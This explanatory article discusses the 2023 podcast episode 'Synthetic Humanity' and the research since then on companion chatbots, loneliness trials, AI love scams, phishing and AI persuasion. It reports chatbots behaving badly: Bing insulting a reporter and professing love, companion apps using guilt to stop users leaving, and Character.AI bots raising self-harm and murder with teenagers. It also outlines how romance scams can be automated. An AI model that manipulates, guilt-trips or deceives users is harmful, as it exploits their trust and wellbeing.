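# "Synthetic Humanity: AI &amp; What's At Stake", the February 2023 podcast episode by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin

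## The episode, its hosts and the chatbots of early 2023

"Synthetic Humanity: AI & What's At Stake" is the 63rd episode of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast about technology's effects on people. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on 16 February 2023. The center's listing on the podcast app Metacast gives a running time of 46 minutes and names only the hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin.

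Center for Humane Technology's *Synthetic Humanity* (2023), the episode's web page, argues that people are about to enter "synthetic relationships", bonds with AI systems that could come to feel as real and important as bonds with other humans. It predicts that companies will race to build the best ones, and that the resulting systems will be far more persuasive than social media because people change most through those they are close to.

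No transcript of the episode appears to be openly available. The Center's page has none, and Metacast advertises transcripts in its app but doesn't show one on the web. Any account of the content therefore relies on the Center's short promotional summary. Where the summary is carelessly worded, Harris and Raskin may have been more careful in the episode itself.

### Two critics of social media

According to a Milken Institute biography, Harris spent three years as a design ethicist at Google, working on how technology should "ethically" steer people's thoughts and actions. His 2013 presentation urging Google to respect its users' attention spread widely, and he left the company at the end of 2015. Raskin led user experience at Mozilla Labs and invented infinite scroll, the design in which a feed keeps loading without end. He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which tries to decode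 animal communication with AI. In 2018, Harris and Raskin founded the Center with Randima Fernando. It briefs lawmakers, trains product designers and campaigns against products that hold people's attention in ways that harm them.

Harris and Raskin are best known from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film by Jeff Orlowski that mixes interviews with a dramatised story about a family and its phones. About 38 million households watched it in its first four weeks. *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), from the podcast The Great Simplification, puts the eventual audience at over 100 million people. In the film, Harris argues that social media companies try to keep people scrolling and get them to come back and bring friends, while earning as much as possible from advertising. Reviewers mostly liked the film, though some complained that it lacked nuance.

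"Synthetic Humanity" extends the same suspicion from the social media feeds of 2020 to the chatbots of February 2023. The Center's first remedy is to stop AI from using "engagement maximizing tools", meaning designs that increase the time or attention users give a product.

### Bing's first weeks

OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject in text, on 30 November 2022. Analysts estimated that it reached 100 million users in about two months. On 7 February Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat window that ran on an OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT". The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released under its own name. Microsoft suggested using the new Bing to plan trips and choose televisions, and opened it to a limited group of testers.

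Some testers had much stranger conversations. Microsoft's chatbot repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, as he recounted in the NPR story *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (WHYY, 2023).

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the most famous conversation with the chatbot, which lasted two hours on the evening of 14 February. He describes it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He asked about its rules, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour, it wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you". Sydney was Microsoft's internal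 code name for the system. Roose answered that he was happily married. The chatbot contradicted him and said that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, followed by more declarations of love.

The column came out on the same day as "Synthetic Humanity", so the episode can hardly be a response to it, and the Center's summary does not mention Bing. The column still illustrated the hosts' thesis vividly, though how much it supported the thesis is a separate question.

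Roose's conversation with Bing shows less about persuasion than it seems to. He was not won over and stayed married, though he was "deeply unsettled" and slept badly. He also admitted that he had pushed the system on purpose. The conversation does show that a chatbot can produce the language of intimacy when its maker wanted a search assistant. Microsoft's review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were a handful among a million testers.

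Microsoft first capped conversations at five turns. Less than a week later, on 22 February, the Associated Press (2023) reported that the company was bringing the chatbot to its phone apps, still with a waitlist. The cap is evidence against the view that companies pursue engagement above all else, since Microsoft deliberately made its product less absorbing. But Harris and Raskin could have cited Microsoft's review of the first week, which said that people were using the chat for "social entertainment" and that the product had found a market for this use, which the company had not fully planned.

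Two essays published on 17 February, the day after Roose's column, raised different concerns about chatbots. *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, in the newsletter The Convivial Society, focuses on loneliness. It goes back to ELIZA, a simple program of the mid-1960s that turned a user's statements into questions, as a therapist might. Although its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, made clear that it was no therapist, his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. That anecdote is better evidence for synthetic relationships than Roose's evening is, because the attachment formed without anyone provoking the machine. Hurst (2023), in *Sassy AIs are not the problem*, thought the talk of personality a distraction. He describes the chatbot as a "funhouse mirror" for the emotions in the web pages it came from, and is more concerned about the companies that will use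 it for surveillance and manipulation. The Center would probably agree with him about the companies. Whether the mirror explanation is right depends on how these systems work.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A large language model learns from text to predict what comes next, and can then write and converse. In a blog post that week, OpenAI explained how it built ChatGPT. Mollman (2023) summarised the post in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft...*. In the first step, pre-training, the model has to predict the next word across billions of sentences. OpenAI's example was "instead of turning left, she turned ___".

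To fill that gap, the program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. In every layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so that by the end the numbers for "turned" also carry traces of "instead" and "left". From those numbers the program computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-3. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Here is the calculation with invented scores and only four candidates:

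| Next word | Score | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 5 | 148.4 | 93.0% |
| around | 2 | 7.4 | 4.6% |
| back | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| toward | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6% |

The program draws one word at random in these proportions. Usually it gets "right", and about one time in twenty it gets "around". It adds the word to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text to find the next word, until it draws a marker that ends the reply.

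At the start of training, the scores are meaningless. The training text supplies the true next word, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In the table, the error is 0.07 if the true word is "right" and 5.07 if it is "toward". Over hundreds of billions of tokens, an automatic procedure makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers (175 billion of them in GPT-3) to reduce these errors. Nobody types in grammar or geography, but a model can't reliably finish a sentence about the capital of France without storing something in those numbers that functions as knowledge of it.

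The second step is fine-tuning. Following OpenAI's guidelines, human reviewers give the model examples of good answers and rank its attempts, and further training makes highly ranked answers more likely. A model's internal numbers stay fixed during a conversation and change only when its developer trains it again, so NPR's story was misleading when it described this stage as a tool getting more refined the more people use it.

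This explains much of Roose's conversation with the chatbot. The model predicts each new word from the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in the input. After an hour of talk about secret desires, a confession is far more probable than it was at the start. A question about rakes makes advice about rakes probable, but the earlier talk is still in the input, so the confessions can return. Roose suspected something like this, and wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human.

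Hurst's explanation, the training text, can't fully account for Bing's behavior, because ChatGPT was also trained on a vast quantity of internet text and users found it much less argumentative. The difference probably lay in the model, the fine-tuning or the hidden instructions that Microsoft placed before each conversation. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had professed love.

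### The Center's technical claims

The Center for Humane Technology's summary briefly explains the technology, and readers can compare four of its claims with what the developers published.

The episode's claim that "ChatGPT is based on GPT-3" is imprecise but roughly right about the model's lineage. OpenAI stated at launch that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which descended from GPT-3. The claim also omits the fine-tuning, an odd omission for this episode. The original GPT-3 was poor at conversation and tended to continue a question with more questions. Training on human preferences turned its successors into something people enjoyed talking to, and a company could use that same training to make a product more ingratiating if it wanted to.

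The Center's claim that ChatGPT "was trained on 45TB of text data" is wrong, though the hosts' argument doesn't depend on it. The number comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, where 45 terabytes is the size of the compressed web text, crawled from 2016 to 2019, before filtering. The researchers removed low-quality and duplicate pages, which left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the total. They then added another collection of web pages, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. OpenAI did not publish a figure for ChatGPT.

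The Center described the model as "not knowledgeable", but "very good at guessing what's next". The second description is fair, but the first was already doubtful in 2023, and "unreliable" would have been a better word. Mollman reported that OpenAI's own post listed "facts about the world" among the things that models learn in pre-training. In the 2020 paper, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly after seeing a set of worked examples, with no documents to consult. The Center was still right to warn readers against trusting the answers, since these models also state falsehoods fluently, and readers can't tell from the wording which statements are false.

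**"The technology behind GPT-3 can also predict protein shapes beyond human abilities."** This claim is also loose, but partly true. GPT-3 does not predict protein shapes. The famous system for that is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built separately and trained on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Both systems use the attention mechanism. ESMFold, which researchers at Meta presented in 2022, is a closer match because it uses a language model that learned to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other models learn to fill in missing words. "Beyond human abilities" is true compared with a person predicting a shape from the sequence alone. Laboratory measurement remained the standard for judging the predictions.

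The summary calls all this "an incredibly sophisticated word predictor". The phrase still describes how the leading models of late 2026 produce text, one token at a time, but it no longer conveys what they can do. Developers now train them extensively on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing code that must run or proofs that must hold, and reward whatever sequence of words succeeds. The models reason at length before they answer, search the web, run programs and correct their own mistakes. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so they had no proofs to copy from their training text. In February 2023, "word predictor" could reassure readers that there was little behind the conversation, even as the Center asked them to believe that the conversation would be powerful enough to change people's lives.

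## Synthetic relationships and the race to build them

The Center for Humane Technology presents the episode's case as a handful of takeaways, in no strict order. As an argument, they run like this:

1. People change most through relationships. The Center asks readers to recall the moments when they "transformed the most", and expects them to find a lover or a friend behind the change. This is an observation, though a loose one, since people also change after an illness or a new job. The argument also needs relationships with machines to work in the same way.
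2. Empathy is "the biggest backdoor to the human mind". In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system that avoids the usual checks. People do lower their guard with someone who seems to understand them, so this too is mostly observation. It would fail for AI if people discounted sympathy that they knew came from a program.
3. AI can now automate empathy. In February 2023 this was part observation, after ELIZA and Bing, and part prediction. It would fail if the appeal were only novelty.
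4. Companies will race to offer the strongest bond. This is a prediction about business, and it fails if such bonds don't pay, or if customers, courts or regulators make them too expensive.
5. The harms of social media will return in a worse form. The Center wrote "exponentially worse" but offered no measure. This prediction could fail even if the other four steps hold, because the bonds might form and do people good, or do nothing much. It also covers persuasion, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

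### How many people have such bonds

The third step came true quickly. In the same month as the episode, the companion chatbot Replika stopped offering erotic role-play. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) recounts that users reported something like grief. Replika restored the feature for existing customers in March.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an app designed for companionship. Figures for American teenagers are much higher. In a 2025 national survey cited in *Living with AI Companions*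 (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), about three-quarters had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month.

These conversations are still a small part of what people do with AI. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages in an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

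### Why one company's restraint does not end the race

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell companion chatbots. Each can maximise engagement or hold back. The profits below, in millions of dollars a year, are invented for illustration.

| | B holds back | B maximises engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| A maximises engagement | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

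If B holds back, A earns 8 by maximising and 6 by holding back. If B maximises, A earns 4 by maximising and 2 by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns more by maximising, and the same is true for B. So they both maximise and earn 4 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would earn if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If A holds back anyway, out of conscience, B's best choice is still to maximise. B takes many of A's customers and earns 8, while A earns 2. Most users still end up with the more absorbing product, and A's investors may look for a new chief executive.

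A penalty for maximising can change the outcome. With a penalty of 3, a company that maximises against a restrained rival gets 5 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 it would get through restraint. Against a maximising rival, it gets 1 instead of 4, which is less than the 2 it would get through restraint. Any penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice in this example, whether it comes from a fine, a jury verdict or customers leaving in disgust. The race dynamic therefore depends on the size of the payoffs and penalties, and it may not hold for a particular product. Microsoft evidently thought it didn't hold for Bing when it capped the chatbot's conversations at five turns.

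There is some evidence that pressuring users to stay both helps and hurts companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations with popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with emotional pressure, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, messages like these increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. But the same tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. A company that measures short-term usage will see the extra activity long before it sees the harm from users quitting or criticizing the app.

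A model trained on many romances might produce a clingy goodbye without anyone planning it. But Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics in the same test, so a company can avoid them if it wants to.

General-purpose models have also become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 for this behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the average rose by almost a point a year. They suspect the cause is training, because developers fine-tune models on people's preferences in single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing. That would produce the result the hosts predicted even if no developer decided to compete on intimacy.

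### Character.AI

Character.AI went further than most companies into the business of synthetic relationships. Its users talk with characters from fiction or ones that users have made up, and many treat them as friends, therapists or lovers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI, about a fifth of Google Search's volume.

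Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after months of romantic and sexual conversation with one of these characters. He had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, cites a press account that the chatbot objected but also wrote that it would die if it lost him. His mother sued that October, in a case the Center for Humane Technology supported. Another family sued in December over J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who had begun to cut himself and withdraw from his parents. One chatbot had brought up self-harm as a way to cope with sadness, and another had suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to limits on screen time. In 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had also died by suicide, sued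 as well.

Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. It settled several of the lawsuits early in 2026, so no jury decided how far the chatbots had caused the deaths. The messages show that the system kept up an intense bond with a child in danger, but not what would have happened to him without it.

On 13 October 2026, Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy* that the company, once worth over $1 billion, had entered Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising or selling an insolvent business. The bankruptcy followed the lawsuits, but that does not establish that they caused it.

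The bankruptcy also put users' private chats up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts with sensitive chat histories, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the sale will include adult users' chat histories but not minors' accounts. The court has yet to approve the sale and is due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

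In terms of the payoff table, Character.AI showed restraint towards minors only after the lawsuits had lowered the payoff from continuing as before. The buyer plans to keep the service running.

### What the trials found

Lawsuits describe the worst outcomes, but the best evidence on ordinary outcomes comes from randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance so that the groups differ at the start only by luck.

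The best-known trial is the 2025 one by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended). In the first version of their paper, they reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users and that personal topics left people slightly lonelier. The regression coefficients were only 0.03 to 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. In a later revision, they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

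The remaining finding is only a correlation, that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This may be because lonely people talk to it more. And because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the hosts' argument, because they varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship by expressing emotion, confiding in the user and showing an interest. Adding this direction while the model runs makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. They could set the amount, λ, anywhere from −1 to +1. Their 2,028 participants each talked with one version for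 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions stayed attached, though. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also expressed more desire for AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no better, with a difference from the cold versions of 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

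This supports the hosts' suspicion that what keeps users coming back doesn't always help them, though it is stronger evidence of a lack of benefit than of harm. The race also has a limit, since attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and people found the warmest version off-putting. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, which leaves companies some room to move towards the peak.

The trials of 2026 are less comforting. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days, using any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants. Those who talked to chatbots enjoyed it, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the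 control group, showed more signs of depression and ate more dinners alone.

Zhao and colleagues instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the other group, and its members met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly.

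Surprisingly, these people mostly used ChatGPT for work and errands. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends, relatives and colleagues instead. A chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when users are not fond of it, a harm that the episode's argument does not predict.

For comparison with social media, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in 2020 that four weeks without Facebook improved people's well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. The outcomes differ, so the two effects are only roughly comparable, but both are small. Neither result suggests anything close to "exponentially worse" for the average user. A few people may suffer badly without it showing in the average, and trials of this size are poor at finding them.

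### Users who report relief

Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, built its forerunner from the messages of a friend who had died. She has argued, including in a 2024 TED talk, that AI companions can relieve loneliness. Some of her users agree. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024 by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, about 30 students (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Any case for banning such products has to account for these reports.

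Experiments support this too. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had only a small effect. Much of the benefit came from empathy, as the hosts would have expected.

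Relief after 15 minutes may not last, though. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a fellow student they didn't know, or writing a one-sentence diary. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, and it improved its users' mood, but only those who texted a person became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks texting a person helped because students could give support as well as receive it. Her team cautioned that isolated older people might gain more from a chatbot than students, who have plenty of people to meet. In a New York pilot programme that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

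The Replika survey has a different weakness because its respondents selected themselves. Most students who found the app useless had deleted it before anyone could ask them. A sample like this can show that an experience exists and suggest what to test. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) is valuable in that way because it reports interviews with 30 people in romances with AI, who describe good, neutral and bad outcomes. Such samples can't show how common each outcome is or whether the chatbot caused it.

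The same problem weakens the surveys with gloomier findings. Zhang and colleagues questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people and had lower well-being, but the associations were small. The researchers measured time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy users may have withdrawn first. According to 404 Media, in another study of more than 2,000 people over a year, chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use, with small effects of similar size.

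Trials also have a limitation, which is that they assign conversations to people who might never have wanted them. That could matter a great deal if the benefit depends on choice, as the title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests. The French result is strong evidence against prescribing chatbots to the public as a cure for loneliness, but weaker evidence about a widower who went looking for one.

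### Keeping engagement maximisation out

The Center didn't specify which "engagement maximizing tools" its first remedy would rule out, and the remedy's effect depends largely on that choice. A rule about goals would stop a company from using minutes per day or return visits as a target when it trains a model or chooses between two versions. A rule about features would forbid particular tricks, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, giving them unpredictable rewards, or sending them unprompted messages urging them to return. Neither rule should penalize a product that people return to because it is useful, as they would to a good tutor.

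Under either rule, a company could ignore minutes of use, train its model on users' ratings of single conversations, and still get a chatbot that people grow attached to without benefiting from it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings overstate how much people will like a warm model after a month. A better rule might require developers to measure how users fare over weeks.

California nearly adopted a version of the remedy. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, as of April 2025 the state's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. It also would have required regular third-party audits. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill.

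Both provisions were gone by the time the governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if it might mislead a reasonable person, and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

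The definition is sensibly broad. It covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots, so it may well cover the general-purpose assistants where most companionship happens. But a chatbot could beg a 15-year-old not to leave, and its maker could still comply with the law as long as the reminders appeared on time. The right to sue penalises companies for missing safeguards but not for maximising engagement, so it barely changes the incentives that drive the race.

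New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also relies on reminders and a suicide protocol. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill for children, AB 1064, on the day he approved SB 243. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 came closest to the Center's remedy, because they barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would need to find out what a company trained its model to do, and the audits that California dropped might have made that possible.

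## Persuasion, impersonation and tests on simulated people

The Center for Humane Technology blames the coming harms on AI's power to "predict, mimic and persuade", and calls AI's persuasive technology "way more powerful than social media's". It says people could program AI to run love scams, to send persuasive emails in a user's own writing style, and to "compel" someone to vote for a particular candidate. All three can work through text alone. In its summary, the Center treats synthetic media (text, images, sound or video made by AI) mainly as written imitation and does not discuss faked video. The hosts discussed cloned voices in their talk the following month.

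There is good reason to expect chatbots to persuade better than social media feeds. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, and its operator learns from clicks and pauses whether a post worked. A chatbot can write a new message for one reader and answer that reader's objections. Only experiments can show how much this matters, and researchers had run some very large ones by late 2026.

### Love scams

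Love scams are expensive to run because they take weeks of attentive texting. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked workers. The insiders described "romance-baiting", in which operators text strangers, befriend those who answer, and eventually talk them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted and befriended targets, following scripts.

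A scammer can automate that work by giving a language model an invented life story, an agenda for the day, summaries of earlier conversations and the latest messages. The model then predicts what such a person would text next, and simpler software adds typing errors and delays. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than the model.

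The researchers also built such a system and tested it on 22 volunteers, who texted an AI partner and a human partner for a week, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI more, and one called its company "almost addictive". The sample was small and drawn from one university's circles, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct test of the Center's claim about empathy, and the result is what the hosts would have predicted. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the conversations, probably because befriending someone looks harmless.

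Most recorded losses from online crime have no known connection with AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts the total above $20 billion, with investment fraud the largest part. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, victims mentioned AI in 22,364 of about a million complaints, and those complaints accounted for 4% of the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that $632 million of the $893 million came from investment scams and that the bureau thinks its count may be too low. Victims may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded $929 million in losses from romance and confidence scams, with or without AI, though romance-baiting probably appears mostly under investment fraud. The FBI did not count AI separately before 2025, so these figures can't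 show a trend.

### Messages from people one knows

A language model can easily imitate someone's emails. Given a few dozen sent messages, it will predict more text with the same greetings, jokes and sentence lengths. The Center imagined such emails coming "from your inbox". An AI with access to an inbox could also identify who is waiting for a reply and about what.

This would weaken a check that people make without noticing. Suppose that a forger wrote one in 1,000 of the messages that claim to come from a certain friend. Suppose also that 95% of her real messages sound like her, but only 5% of forgeries do. When a message sounds right, the chance that it is forged is

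(0.001 × 0.05) ÷ (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.95),

or about one in 19,000. If AI raises the share of convincing forgeries to 95%, the chance goes back up to one in 1,000, and her familiar style has told the recipient nothing. The recipient can still telephone her. That is a reasonable precaution before sending money, but nobody will do it for every message.

Experiments on phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link) show that AI can personalise a deception cheaply. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent emails to 101 people. Generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and by a fully automated AI system each got 54%, but the AI could write to far more people. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), AI wrote emails using public social media data.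 Language models judging these emails scored them at 75% to 92% for personalisation, compared with 8.6% for real targeted phishing. Neither study tested messages forged to look as if they came from a friend.

There is less evidence of a wider loss of trust, and it concerns news rather than private messages. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of a faked video of Barack Obama. The video deceived few of them but left more of them uncertain, and those who were uncertain tended to have less trust in news on social media. In the Reuters Institute's annual surveys, which cover more than 40 countries, average trust in news stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025, while chatbots spread widely.

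### The largest study of AI persuasion

Political persuasion is the best studied of the Center's examples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements of that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group.

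A ten-point effect therefore doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. It could come from everyone moving ten points or from one person in five moving fifty, and someone who goes from 70 to 80 already agreed. The average effect across the study's conditions was 9.4 points. The researchers then varied the ingredients separately:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
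| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training here means everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including fine-tuning. The row on facts helps to explain several others. Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim, but their claims also became less accurate. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%.

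The last row fits poorly with the Center's picture of an AI that "'knows' us personally" and guides us as a friend would. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways to personalise the AI's replies: they put a participant's views and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with personal details, and used those details to choose replies. Each method added less than one point.

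Other results on personalisation are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent, but also large studies in which personalisation added little to a good generic prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong person did worse than generic ones.

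These experiments test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has personal information about someone in advance. Even without that information, it can respond to what the person types, so every conversation involves some tailoring. Political views and demographics are also a poor substitute for what someone confides over months. The results are strong evidence against the fear of microtargeting (fitting political messages to personal data), but weaker evidence against the fear that a trusted companion chatbot could sway people.

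The models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, which supports the hosts' emphasis on interaction. But the gain may not have come from a bond, because a conversation also gives the model several chances to argue and room for many more claims than a 200-word message.

### Champions, canvassers and campaign adverts

A later experiment helps to separate the effect of the bond from that of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply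 length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

For the slower AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned fell most, each by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how understood people felt fell by 7. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. There was little sign in these 14-minute conversations about policy that empathy is "the biggest backdoor to the human mind".

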